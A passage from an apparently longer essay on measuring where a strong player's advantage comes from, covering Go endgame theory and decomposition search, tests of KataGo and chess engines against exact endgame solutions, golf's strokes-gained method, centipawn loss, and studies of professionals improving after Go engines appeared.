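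The three moves change the sum of the means by +5, −3 and +3 with correct play, and by +3, −5 and +3 with the mistake. Black loses those 4 points because Black's first move gains 2 points less than it should have and White's reply gains 2 points more.

Adding other regions changes how many points the mistake loses, even if the three switches stay the same. Suppose the board also has 49 smaller switches, {4.9|−4.9}, {4.8|−4.8} and so on down to {0.1|−0.1}. (These fractions would not occur as scores in Go, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) All the new means are zero, so the sum of the means is still 9. With correct play, Black gains 5, White gains 4.9, Black gains 4.8, and so on. Black's net gain is 2.5, so the score is 9 + 2.5 = 11.5. If Black starts with {4|−2}, the score is 9 + 3 − 2.5 = 9.5, so the same mistake now loses only 2 points.

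White still takes the {10|0} that Black left behind, but White would have had a move almost as good anyway. From then on, both players reach the remaining regions slightly earlier than they otherwise would have, and these small gains cancel. Black therefore loses 2, the difference between the best move, worth 5, and the move Black made, worth 3. Berlekamp's tax gives the same answer more directly. At a tax of 5 per move, a move that gains 3 has a net loss of 2.

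The mistake can also lose no points. If we add one more {10|0} to the original three switches, Black scores 14 after either first move, because each player gets one of the two large regions either way.

| What is on the board | Correct first move | Starting with the third switch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| the three switches | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| the three switches and 49 smaller ones | 11.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
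| the three switches and a second ten-point switch | 14 | 14 | 0 |

For any collection of switches, there is a formula that covers all three cases. List the temperatures of the regions hotter than the one that Black plays, from the highest down, as $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k$, and let $s$ be the temperature of the region that Black plays. Playing it too early pushes every hotter region one place back in the order, so each of them goes to the other player. If both sides play correctly afterwards, the cost is

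$$2\left[(t_1-t_2)+(t_3-t_4)+\dots\right]$$

If $k$ is odd, the last temperature is paired with $s$. In the first row of the table, the only pair is 5 and 3, so the cost is 2 × 2 = 4. In the second row, the gaps within the pairs add up to 1, half the distance from 5 to 3, so the cost is 2. In the third row, the two fives are paired, so the cost is 0. The cost is always between 0 and $2(t_1 - s)$.

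The number of points a move loses therefore depends on more than the region where Black moved. The 2 points by which the move fell short of the best one available are a local quantity, but the actual loss can be 4 points or nothing, depending on whether the opponent has another move that is nearly as good. Real boards usually lie between these extremes, and a board with many regions of gradually decreasing size is close to the middle case. *Temperatures of games and coupons* (Berlekamp, 2017) recommends creating that case artificially when studying complicated Go positions, by adding a stack of coupons that players can take instead of moving on the board.

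### Chilling and the last point

Hanner's range leaves the result uncertain by up to the largest temperature. Once that temperature has fallen to 1, the uncertainty is at most one point, but one point often decides a game. Means and temperatures alone are not enough to determine the exact result.

Take two small regions. The first is {2|0}, a single white stone that Black can capture and White can save. The second is {3|{2|0}}, in which Black can secure 3 points, or White can move first and leave {2|0} behind. The means are 1 and 2, and both temperatures are 1. If Black moves first, the score must be 3 or 4, and it depends on where Black starts:

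- Black captures the single stone for 2 points. White moves in the second region and leaves {2|0}, which Black takes for another 2. The total is 4.
- Black secures 3 points in the second region. White saves the single stone. The total is 3.

White has the opposite preference and, when moving first, should start in the second region. Black then scores 2, but would score 3 if White saved the single stone first. The regions have equal temperatures, so neither player can use temperature to choose between them.

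Berlekamp and Wolfe analyze such positions by chilling them, which is essentially cooling by one point. Chilling turns {2|0} into {1|1}, where Black has 1 point whoever moves, and the players compete only over who makes the move. This is usually written 1∗, where ∗ (pronounced "star") is the game {0|0}. The second region becomes {2|2∗}, which is 2 plus an infinitesimal called "up", written ↑, that is greater than zero but smaller than every positive number.

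On the chilled board, the score is now 3 in all cases, apart from the infinitesimals. But chilling taxes each player one point per move, and the real board has no such tax. If Black makes two moves and White makes one, Black has been taxed one more point than White and gets it back when we return to the real board, for a score of 4. If they make one move each, the taxes cancel and the score is 3. The last move is therefore worth one real point, and the sum of the infinitesimals determines who can get it. Here the sum is ↑ + ∗, where whoever moves first can also move last.

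A thermograph doesn't show infinitesimals above a temperature of zero, apart from some traces at the very bottom, and Berlekamp points out that it doesn't contain enough information to add them. Infinitesimals matter a great deal in *Mathematical Go*, which includes 22 full-board problems. According to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly. Losing one point therefore loses the game, and even KataGo doesn't always find the winning move.

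### Decomposition search

Solving such problems by hand takes expertise and patience. *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 1999) describes a program that solves them automatically. The program builds on *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (Müller and Gasser, 1996) and works in the following steps.

1. **Find the safe stones.** The program uses an extension of an algorithm by David Benson, which identifies chains that the opponent cannot capture even with unlimited moves in a row. It also marks the territory that these chains enclose and counts it. In Müller and Gasser's example, Black has six points of safe territory and White has four, so the rest of the board starts from a score of +2.

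2. **Split the board.** The program removes everything that is safe and groups the remaining points into connected areas. Their example has seven.

3. **Search each area on its own.** From every local position, the program tries moves by both colours, including several in a row by the same colour, until no useful move is left. It then scores the final positions. A rough estimate for the size of this search in an area of $n$ empty points is $2^n n!$, or about 3.7 billion for ten points. But many sequences lead to the same position, and ten points can have at most $3^{10}$ = 59,049 different arrangements, so it helps greatly to store positions that the program has already seen. It also skips some moves that are provably worse than others. For instance, in a corridor, the best move is always the one closest to the entrance.

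4. **Combine the results into a value for each area.** One of the areas in the example comes out as {{0|−2}|−3}. This is the {3|{2|0}} from the chilling example with the colours reversed.

5. **Compare the incentives of the moves.** The incentive of a black move from $G$ to $G^L$ is $G^L-G$, the improvement that the move makes, where subtracting a game means adding it with the colours swapped. An incentive is itself a game, not a number. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, the move is optimal and the program plays it without searching any further.

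6. **If no incentive dominates, search the candidates.** Incentives are only partially ordered, so two of them may be incomparable. The program then runs a minimax search, which assumes best play by both sides, over the moves whose incentives no other move beats.

The three switches need only the fifth step. Black's incentive in {10|0} is 10 − {10|0} = {10|0}. In {6|0} it is {6|0}, and in {4|−2} it is also {6|0}, because the incentive doesn't depend on who is ahead in the region. {10|0} is at least as good as {6|0} if Black can keep the total from falling below zero when White moves first in the sum of {10|0} and {0|−6}, which is {6|0} with the colors reversed. If White moves {10|0} to 0, Black moves {0|−6} to 0. If White takes the 6 points, Black takes 10. The total never ends below zero, so {10|0} dominates {6|0}.

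By contrast, the pair {14|{4|−4}} and {6|−6} needs the sixth step. Black's incentives there are {{18|10}|0} and {12|0}, and the difference between them favours whoever moves first, so neither dominates. Black should play in {6|−6} if only these two regions are left, but in {14|{4|−4}} if the board has many other switches just below temperature 7. No ranking of the two moves would be right on every board, so the partial order correctly leaves them unranked.

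Splitting the board greatly reduces the search required. Müller (2000), in slides also titled *Decomposition Search*, compares this approach with alpha-beta, the standard method of searching the whole board while skipping branches that cannot affect the result. The test starts with one area from an endgame problem and adds the others one at a time.

| Areas in play | Contested points | Positions searched by decomposition search | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
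|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 39 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 | 5,905 |
| 4 | 16 | 42 | 1,097,589 |
| 6 | 20 | 48 | 463,941,123 |

The work alpha-beta search must do grows exponentially with the size of the whole problem, while the work for decomposition search grows exponentially only with the size of the individual areas. One of the hardest problems in *Mathematical Go*, number C.11, has 29 areas on a full-size board. Müller's program found a perfect sequence of 62 moves for it in 1.1 seconds, after searching 420 local positions.

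This speed depends on favourable cases. In Wolfe's summary of results on sums of small abstract games, F. L. Morris showed that playing them perfectly is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method can handle all large cases in a reasonable time. David Moews showed that the problem is already NP-hard when every part has the form {a|{b|c}}, one step more complicated than a switch. Sorting by temperature solves a sum of any number of switches, but with slightly richer regions, the best order of play can be hard to find even when the values of the parts are easy to find. Even then, Hanner's strategy takes little computation and guarantees the player who moves first a score of at least the sum of the means.

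### How much of a game this covers

Exact analysis of this kind covers only a small part of Go. Problem C.11 has 89 contested points, about a quarter of the board, and its composers designed it to split into independent areas. In his slides, Müller asks whether such studies are "really Go". He answers that the local situations and their values are realistic, but that the areas are fully independent, the territories are completely safe and there is almost no ko. Real endgames usually still involve complications from the middlegame.

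Safety is the first condition to fail. Müller and Gasser show a problem in which one missing stone leaves several white chains not quite safe, because Black could capture them by making every move in three different areas. No sensible opponent would allow this, but the possibility means that the three areas are not strictly independent, so the program can't treat them separately without giving up its guarantee. Even the problems in *Mathematical Go* needed changes for this reason, and Husna used versions with rearranged stones, in which a program can prove that the walls are safe.

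Programs can treat nearly safe stones as safe, or search only the most promising moves in a large area, but the results are then estimates. Müller and Gasser note that a program can sometimes calculate upper and lower bounds on an area's value instead, by restricting the moves of one player at a time. If the bounds are good enough to prove a win by half a point, the program doesn't need the exact value.

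This decomposition doesn't work in the opening or in most of the middlegame, where a stone can affect fights all over the board. Müller suggests that decomposition search also suits other games that sometimes split into independent parts, such as Amazons and Snort. Most tasks people care about don't split into independent parts.

Where the conditions do hold, Go endgames come closer than anything else to a directly measurable local contribution. The sum of the means is a function of the position, and it equals the score when the game ends, so it can serve as the $f$ in the general form of the performance difference lemma. Each move changes the mean of only one region, so one can calculate that change without looking at the rest of the board. The changes add up exactly to the difference between the final score and the initial sum of means. The values come from a proof, so no evaluator error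 can shift credit between moves.

The loss form, with a perfect player as the strong policy, gives a second exact account. It assigns Black's mistake in the three-switch position a loss of the full 4 points. These losses also add up to the total, but each one depends on the whole board, as the table shows. The first account is better for comparing how well two players handle a type of region, and the second is better for finding which move lost the game.

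Both accounts are in points. If only winning counts, the same 4-point mistake turns a win into a loss when White leads by 11.5 points elsewhere, but doesn't change the result when White leads by 9.5.

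## Strong engines tested against exact endgame solutions

In Go endgames that split into independent regions, a solver can check a superhuman engine's choices move by move. If KataGo's strength came from perfect local play, it should find the most valuable local move almost every time. Husna and Müller tested this by checking KataGo's moves with Müller's decomposition search program, and Husna's thesis describes the same experiments in more detail.

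The test needs special endgames because nobody can solve Go on a normal 361-point board. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) proves the value of boards with up to 30 points, such as 5×6.

### Four sets of positions

Husna and Müller started with the 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, in their original form and in a modified form that the solver can split into regions. They then had the solver play nine of the modified problems to the end and kept the 126 positions along the way as a set called "perfect games". For the last set, they took C.11, the problem with 29 areas, left between 1 and 21 areas open, and turned the rest into settled territory. They played these smaller problems out in the same way to get 371 positions.

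They tested KataGo version 1.12.4 with a strong neural network and a much smaller one rated about 6,400 Elo points lower on KataGo's own scale. Each network chose moves first without search, then with a search of 100 visits, or a tree of 100 positions. A move was correct if it led to the best final score with perfect play afterwards. For White in these half-point problems, that means a winning move. KataGo's choices vary between runs, so the results are averages over five runs.

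| Set | Positions | Weak network | Strong network | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are much easier because their positions often have between four and ten winning moves and get smaller as the solver plays them out. Most of the original and modified problems have only one or two winning moves. The 73.6% is therefore a better guide than the 98.3% to how KataGo handles a hard endgame, though Berlekamp and Wolfe composed these problems to be hard and ordinary games rarely contain anything like them.

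Husna and Müller also had KataGo play matches against the solver. KataGo played White from 120 positions in the perfect games, all winning for White, and kept the win in 109 (90.8%). (The search used 500 visits per move according to the paper and 100 according to the thesis.) The win rate is lower than 98.3% because a single mistake is enough to lose. If mistakes were independent, a player who got 98.3% of moves right would get six in a row right about 90% of the time. KataGo won every match from 333 positions in the C.11 subsets.

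### Winning without the best incentive

In most positions from the two larger sets, one incentive dominates all the others. For these positions, Husna and Müller checked separately whether KataGo's move led to the best final score and whether it had the best incentive. The strong network's results were as follows.

| Set | Positions | Search | Best final score | Best incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
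| Perfect games | 125 | none | 92.6% | 82.4% |
| Perfect games | 125 | 100 visits | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| C.11 subsets | 345 | none | 100% | 72.8% |
| C.11 subsets | 345 | 100 visits | 100% | 73.8% |

In the C.11 subsets, KataGo never chose a move that lost a point. But in about 90 of the 345 positions, it chose a move without the best incentive.

Both can be true because a move without the best incentive can still be optimal. In the earlier example with two ten-point switches, Black scores 14 whether Black starts in one of them or in {4|−2}. Either way, one of Black's two moves gains 5 points in mean value and the other gains 3, with the larger gain first if Black starts in a ten-point switch.

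About a quarter of KataGo's moves in the C.11 subsets would therefore count as errors if judged by incentives, but none would if judged by final scores. This matters for decomposing an engine's advantage because a locally suboptimal move may not have lowered the final score.

Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo looks for any win and doesn't distinguish small differences in the strength of moves, which fits the way it learns. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator explains that the network mainly predicts the next move and each player's chance of winning. It learns to predict the moves that its search prefers and the winners of games it plays against itself. If five moves all win, the result of the game doesn't train the network to prefer the one with the best incentive.

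KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score, but the moves in question lead to the same score with perfect play. Even a program that maximized only points would therefore have no basis for choosing between them, unless it predicted mistakes later. The solver looks for dominating incentives because they save it a search of the whole board, whereas KataGo searches the whole board anyway. This explanation is partly a guess, since Husna and Müller say their experiments were not detailed enough to establish why KataGo misses these moves.

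### When more search makes the choice worse

A search of 100 visits may be too small for superhuman play, judging by Wang and colleagues' ratings. Husna and Müller also doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved fairly steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

Each visit adds a position to KataGo's search tree, and the network evaluates it. A move's value is the average of the evaluations below it in the tree. The next visit goes to the move with the best combination of value and an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves to which the network initially gave a high probability and shrinks as a move gets more visits. These initial probabilities have a large influence early in the search, but the averages matter more as visits accumulate, so deeper search helps only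 if the network can distinguish winning positions from losing ones further down the tree.

In the original version of problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1. KataGo's network gives K1 a probability of 10% and gives three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%, according to Haque, Husna and colleagues in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. As the search grows, KataGo switches between the three losing moves and never settles on K1, even with 200,000 visits. It puts White's chance of winning at 30–34%, when the correct figure is 100%.

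The modified version of C.11 has four winning moves. KataGo starts choosing one of them, P9, after about 1,600 visits, but switches to a losing move, C5, when it searches deeper. It gives high win rates to both winning and losing moves, so small evaluation errors can change its choice. Husna and Müller conclude that in several of these endgames, KataGo's correct choices are due more to chance than to understanding.

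Husna and Müller also found mistakes in simple endgames, particularly those with long corridors of similar value. A corridor is a narrow strip of territory that the opponent can enter from one end. In the simplest kind, Black can close the corridor by filling its first point and keep the rest, or White can move in and shorten it by one point. Cooling gives corridors of two, three, four and five points temperatures of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16.

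These differences are small, but final scores are whole numbers, so with perfect play afterwards the wrong choice loses either nothing or at least a full point. Suppose it is White's turn and the only corridors left have three and two points. If White enters the longer one, Black gets 1 point. If White enters the shorter one, Black closes the longer one and gets 2. With corridors of four and three points, Black gets 3 either way. A slight misjudgment of the corridors can therefore leave the score unchanged on one board but lose a game decided by half a point on another.

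Husna and Müller write that KataGo's network has not learned the correct relative values of such moves and often prefers a simple capture worth slightly less. In one 9×9 position, KataGo lost as White against the solver, and the solver then won as White by playing the moves in a completely different order.

### Chess endgames

Endgame tablebases store exact solutions for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. They give the result of each move with perfect play, but they don't divide that result into local gains, so they can show only whether a move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

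*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested version 0.27 of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in all three- and four-piece endgames where a mistake was possible. Using the strong network and 400 simulations per move, the program made no mistakes in three-piece endgames and 714 in about 20.6 million four-piece positions. The network alone made 47,581 mistakes in the same four-piece positions. More than half of the 714 mistakes were in endgames where each side has a king and a pawn.

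These error rates are far lower than KataGo's on the *Mathematical Go* problems, but the difference is weak evidence about which program is better, because the chess sets contain every position of a given type, including many easy ones, while the Go problems are a small collection of hard ones.

Search also made some choices worse in chess, but deeper search fixed them in the cases Haque and colleagues examined. In one position, the network's first choice won, but the search chose a drawing move until about 2,700 simulations, when the tree was deep enough to confirm the win. In another, the program needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. A chess search can often reach positions where the result is clear, but in C.11 the players can take the regions in so many orders that the search depends on the network's evaluations for much longer.

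*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish 15.1, whose network is small and fast, with Leela Chess Zero 0.29.0, whose network is much larger, in endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawing positions, while Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. In the four groups of positions tested with a 400-node search, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

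Some of these mistakes were in positions that look easy. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network made mistakes in only 0.26% of winning positions, but the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions where it did. Human players rarely miss capturing such a pawn. As in Go, an engine can be very strong overall without always taking an obvious local gain.

### Newer programs and the limits of the tests

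The 73.6% figure comes from an old version of KataGo. Version 1.12.4 dates from February 2023, according to KataGo's training site. A larger and stronger series of networks followed in May 2024, and in 2026 the project moved to transformers, the type of network that language models use. There appears to be no published repeat of the endgame test with these newer networks.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) ran a newer test of the same kind on smaller games. They trained their own AlphaZero-style programs and checked them against perfect solvers. In Connect Four, 78.5% of the program's moves matched the solver's, and all 60 games contained at least one mistake. However, the solver ranks faster wins higher, so a winning move could count as a mistake, much as a Go move can win without having the best incentive.

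In their other game, Chomp, a mistake always gives away a win, so this complication doesn't arise. Players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. On a 10×11 board, the program found a winning move only 47.4% of the time when one existed. Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training, and a new program made no mistakes in 60 games. The same kind of network could therefore learn a rule when shown the right moves, though the first program had not learned it from the results of its own games.

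The Go results have other limits besides their age. The 126 perfect-game positions come from only nine problems and the 371 C.11 positions from one, so many of them differ by only a move or two. In the sets of 22 problems, one problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. Some of the decline at deeper search may therefore be noise, although C.3 and C.11 show that deeper search really can fail.

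Positions without a dominating incentive would be especially useful because the best local move there depends on the rest of the board. The study has only 8 from the perfect games and 26 from the C.11 subsets. The strong network with 100 visits got 7 of the 8 and 25 of the 26 right, but the samples are too small to show whether such positions are harder for KataGo.

Even with these limits, the tests show that perfect local play can't explain the advantage over humans of the KataGo version tested, because that version makes mistakes even where every local value is known. Better local play than a human's could still account for part of the advantage. Measuring that part would require giving professionals the same positions and comparing their losses with KataGo's. None of these studies did so, and professionals might well miss more than a quarter of the *Mathematical Go* problems too.

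## Sorting an advantage by type of decision in golf, chess and Go

Exact values like those in the Go endgame problems exist for only a small share of the decisions that separate strong players from weak ones. For the rest, analysts have to estimate what each position is worth. In golf they can do this from millions of recorded shots by human professionals, while in chess and Go they mostly rely on an engine. In all three games, they then score each decision and add up the scores for each type of decision.

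### Strokes gained

Golfers try to get a ball into each of 18 holes in as few strokes as possible. Broadie (2012), in *Assessing Golfer Performance on the PGA TOUR*, measures the quality of each stroke against a benchmark, $J(d,c)$. This is the average number of strokes that a player on the PGA Tour, the main professional circuit in the United States, needs to finish the hole from distance $d$ with the ball in condition $c$. The condition is the kind of ground the ball lies on: the tee, where the hole starts, the fairway (short grass), the rough (long grass), sand, or the green, the smooth area around the hole. The strokes gained by shot $i$ are

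$$g_i=J(d_i,c_i)-J(d_{i+1},c_{i+1})-1$$

Tour players hole half of their putts from eight feet and rarely need three, so the benchmark is about 1.5 strokes. Holing the putt gains 1.5 − 0 − 1 = 0.5 strokes, where the 1 is the stroke itself. Missing it and leaving the ball an inch from the hole loses half a stroke, since 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. An average Tour putter's gains from this distance therefore average to zero, just as a baseline policy's own advantages do.

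Broadie illustrates the method with two golfers who both take three strokes on a hole where the Tour average is 3.2.

| Stroke | Golfer A | Golfer B |
|---|---|---|
| First | reaches the green, 16 feet from the hole: +0.4 | misses the green and lands in the rough: −0.4 |
| Second | putts an inch short: −0.2 | chips to within four feet: +0.5 |
| Third | taps in: 0 | holes the putt: +0.1 |
| Total | +0.2 | +0.2 |

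A and B have the same score, but A gained strokes with the long shot and B with the short one. A player's total strokes gained on a hole equals the benchmark at the tee minus the number of strokes taken. This identity is the gain form of the performance difference lemma, with an average professional as the baseline.

Golf suits this method unusually well. No opponent interferes with the ball, the result is already a sum of strokes, and a few facts about the ball's position predict most of what follows. The Tour also records where every shot starts and ends, to within an inch for putts and a foot for other shots. Broadie used more than eight million of these shots, hit from 2003 to 2010. He modelled each round's strokes gained as the sum of the player's skill, the difficulty of the course that day and a random error, because courses differ in difficulty and wind can make the same course harder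 on a given day.

### Where Tiger Woods gained his strokes

In those years, Tiger Woods gained 3.20 strokes per round on an average Tour field, and the next-best player, Jim Furyk, gained 2.12. Broadie's figures don't support many golfers' belief that Woods was the best because he putted the best. Geoff Ogilvy, a former US Open winner, described this in 2010 as something every player on the Tour knew.

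| Type of shot | Shots per round, Tour average | Woods's gain per round | Gain per shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long game (over 100 yards from the hole) | 32.2 | 2.08 | 0.065 |
| Short game (within 100 yards, except putts) | 9.8 | 0.42 | 0.043 |
| Putting | 29.1 | 0.70 | 0.024 |
| All shots | 71.1 | 3.20 | 0.045 |

(The last column is approximate because it divides Woods's gains by the average player's number of shots.) Woods ranked third in putting among the 299 players with at least 120 rounds, but putting accounted for only 22% of his advantage, while the long game accounted for 65%. He gained 1.01 strokes per round from shots between 150 and 250 yards, more than from all his putts.

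Because the parts add up to the total, they can be divided further. Woods gained 0.66 strokes per round on shots from 150 to 200 yards. A typical player hits about seven of these per round, so he gained roughly 0.09 per shot. He gained only 0.21 strokes per round on putts from within six feet, although there are 16 of them per round. The same method can break down a change in form. When Woods's advantage fell by three strokes per round between 2009 and 2010, he lost about 1.2 of them in the long game and 0.9 each in the short game and putting.

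Broadie also asked what separates Tour players from one another in general. Some players gain many strokes in the long game and others lose many, whereas their short games differ much less. The long game accounts for 72% of the variation in skill, putting for 17% and the short game for 11%. (This calculation leaves out the small amounts that come from correlations between the three skills.)

Broadie warns that these percentages don't measure how important each skill is. If every professional drove the ball 320 yards down the middle of the fairway, driving would explain none of the differences in their scores, even though nobody could compete on the Tour without that skill.

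The division would probably be different with an amateur baseline. Making a hole 100 yards longer adds an average of 0.41 strokes to a Tour player's score and about 0.66 to the score of an amateur who usually shoots 90. These amateurs also make only half of their five-foot putts. Woods would have a far larger advantage over them, but the long game might not still account for 65% of it.

### A tree in the way

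If the benchmark describes the ball's position incompletely, it can assign a loss to the wrong shot. Suppose a player on a 440-yard hole drives into the rough behind a tree, 200 yards from the hole. The tree blocks the direct route, so the next shot only knocks the ball back to the fairway, 180 yards from the hole. If the benchmark doesn't account for the tree, it assigns most of the loss to the second shot, although the drive caused the problem.

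Broadie therefore adds a category for recovery shots, in which an obstacle blocks the way to the hole. His benchmark values give the following results for this example.

| | Ball recorded as in the rough | Ball recorded as needing recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | −0.34 | −0.79 |
| Shot back to the fairway | −0.66 | −0.21 |
| Total | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The Tour's database doesn't mark recovery shots, so Broadie had to infer them. His program looks for shots that travel less than 40% of the distance to the hole or go more than 15 degrees off line, and then for other players' shots from nearly the same spot. Some shots inevitably get the wrong label, but this doesn't change the total, as with any error in the evaluator.

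Strokes gained also doesn't separate a golfer's decisions from their execution. Before each shot, the golfer chooses a club and a target, then has to hit the ball as intended. Broadie doesn't study these choices and assumes that Tour players make them nearly optimally. Woods's 2.08 strokes may therefore come much more from how he hit the ball than from what he decided to do. This is mostly not a problem in board games, where carrying out a chosen move takes no skill.

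### Centipawn loss in chess

A chess game has no running score, so analysts usually take one from an engine. Engines traditionally express their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is the evaluation after the engine's preferred move minus the evaluation after the player's move. The average loss over all of a player's moves is a common measure of accuracy, and a lower number is better.

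This resembles the loss form of the lemma, since it takes positions from the human's games and values from the engine. But to find how much each phase of the game contributes, we have to multiply its average loss by its number of moves. Suppose a player makes 10 opening moves with an average loss of 10 centipawns, 20 middlegame moves with an average of 40, and 10 endgame moves with an average of 20. The losses are 100, 800 and 200 centipawns, so the middlegame accounts for 73% of the total of 1,100, which the overall average of 27.5 centipawns per move doesn't show.

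If an engine's evaluation of a position always equalled its evaluation after the best move, the change in evaluation from the start of a game to the end would equal the opponent's total loss minus the player's. In practice, the engine often finds something new when it searches the next position, and the evaluation changes even though neither player made a mistake. The difference between the two players' losses then no longer exactly equals the total change.

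A bigger problem is that a chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, not a margin in pawns. A player who is a queen and two rooks ahead can give back a rook, a loss of about 500 centipawns, and win easily. In a level endgame, a loss of 60 centipawns may turn a draw into a defeat. Analysts can reduce this problem by capping large evaluations or converting them into expected results, but the measured contributions then depend on the cap or conversion they choose.

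The average also depends on the positions a player gets. In a quiet position, many moves are nearly as good as the best one, so a player who exchanges pieces early may have a low centipawn loss without being stronger. If an engine scores its own games at the same search depth, its loss is close to zero by construction. Centipawn loss can therefore help locate a human's mistakes, but not those the engine would also make.

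### What professionals learned from Go engines

Two large studies have used an engine to score the moves of professional Go players and test whether the players improved once they could train with superhuman programs. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019. Midway through this period, in February 2017, an update to a program called Leela gave the public its first Go engine stronger than the best human. Professionals may not use engines during a game, so any improvement must come from what they learned beforehand.

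Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, a later program, to evaluate 749,190 moves, which took about three months of computing. They evaluated 30 moves per game, so the main results concern only the opening. For each of a player's first 15 moves, they subtracted the win probability after Leela Zero's preferred move from the win probability after the actual move, then averaged the differences.

Before the release in February 2017, professional Go players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move. Afterwards, the average loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%, and the improvement eventually reached about 1.3 points. Their play had already been improving, but the improvement per quarter was about 17 times as large after the release. Players also chose Leela Zero's favourite move more often and made about a third fewer moves that lost 10 percentage points or more.

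Everyone could download the new programs, so the study has no clean control group. Choi and colleagues compared players under 27 with older ones, expecting the younger players to use the programs more. The younger group improved more, by 0.20 to 0.27 percentage points per move. Players from China and South Korea also improved more than players from Japan, where interest in the programs was lower. Since the comparison groups used the programs too, these differences probably understate the effect. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment with something closer to a real control group. Players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

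The effect per move gets smaller when Choi and colleagues include later moves. The younger group's extra improvement is 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. Multiplying by the number of moves each player makes gives totals of about 3.0 points for the first 30 moves and 4.5 for the first 180. Each player's 75 moves after the first 30 therefore added about 1.5 points, or 0.02 per move, about a tenth of the average over the first 30.

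Choi and colleagues suggest that players learn most in the opening because it has the most possible moves and the most uncertainty about them. They also found that younger players began to win more often against older ones. Better opening moves account for only about 19% of that improvement after controlling for other factors such as rank. The rest could come from better play later in the game, or from skills that an average over 15 moves doesn't capture.

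Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, cover a much longer period, with more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They also compared the win probabilities of human moves with those of an engine's moves, and found that human decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues conclude that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

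In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player and blogger tuesdaybornwhale rejects this conclusion. The post points out that the study uses only the first 60 moves of each game, after earlier work by a related group found no improvement beyond that point. Experts play most of these moves from memory, so they may just have memorised sequences the engines recommend. By this account, a tournament player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and the decisions that matter most come later.

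Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. They argued that, if it did, the improvement should disappear once a game reached a position nobody had played before, but it didn't. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale replies that this test suits chess better than Go, because Go players memorise sequences for one corner at a time and the corners hardly affect each other early on. In one of the blogger's games, the full-board position was already new at move 7, yet both players were still following memorised local sequences at move 36.

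This objection to the test seems strong, but it doesn't show that professionals learned nothing else. Memorised moves are still better moves. Under the lemma, a good move counts the same whether the player remembered it or calculated it, so the dispute is about what humans understood, not whether their openings improved.

Neither study shows where engines' remaining advantage comes from. In Choi and colleagues' data, professionals still lost an average of about 1.7 percentage points per opening move after the release, so the opening could still be a large part of the gap even though humans improved most there. If humans cut their losses against an engine from 10 points to 5 in the opening but still lose 20 in the middlegame, the opening accounts for all of the improvement but only a fifth of the remaining gap. If they still lose only 2 points in the middlegame, the improvement is the same,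 but the opening accounts for most of that gap.

### Two stones against KataGo

On even terms, humans no longer win often enough for their results to measure the gap. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human Elo rating below 3,900 and that of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, at 5,185, a rating that could only come from games against other programs. A handicap makes the comparison more informative, and it gives the answer in points. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which was worth about 18 points to him. (As an interviewee explains to Lantz in *go lives*, KataGo received only half a point of komi.)

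Shin also had more time. According to 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers chose the handicap and the time limits to give both sides roughly equal chances.

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and the third by 11.5 points (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). Subtracting each winning margin from the initial 18 points gives the net points Shin conceded during that game.

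| Game | Moves | Result for Shin | Net points conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | lost by resignation | the whole lead, at least 18 |
| 19 July | 290 | won by 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 21 July | 221 | won by 11.5 | 6.5 |

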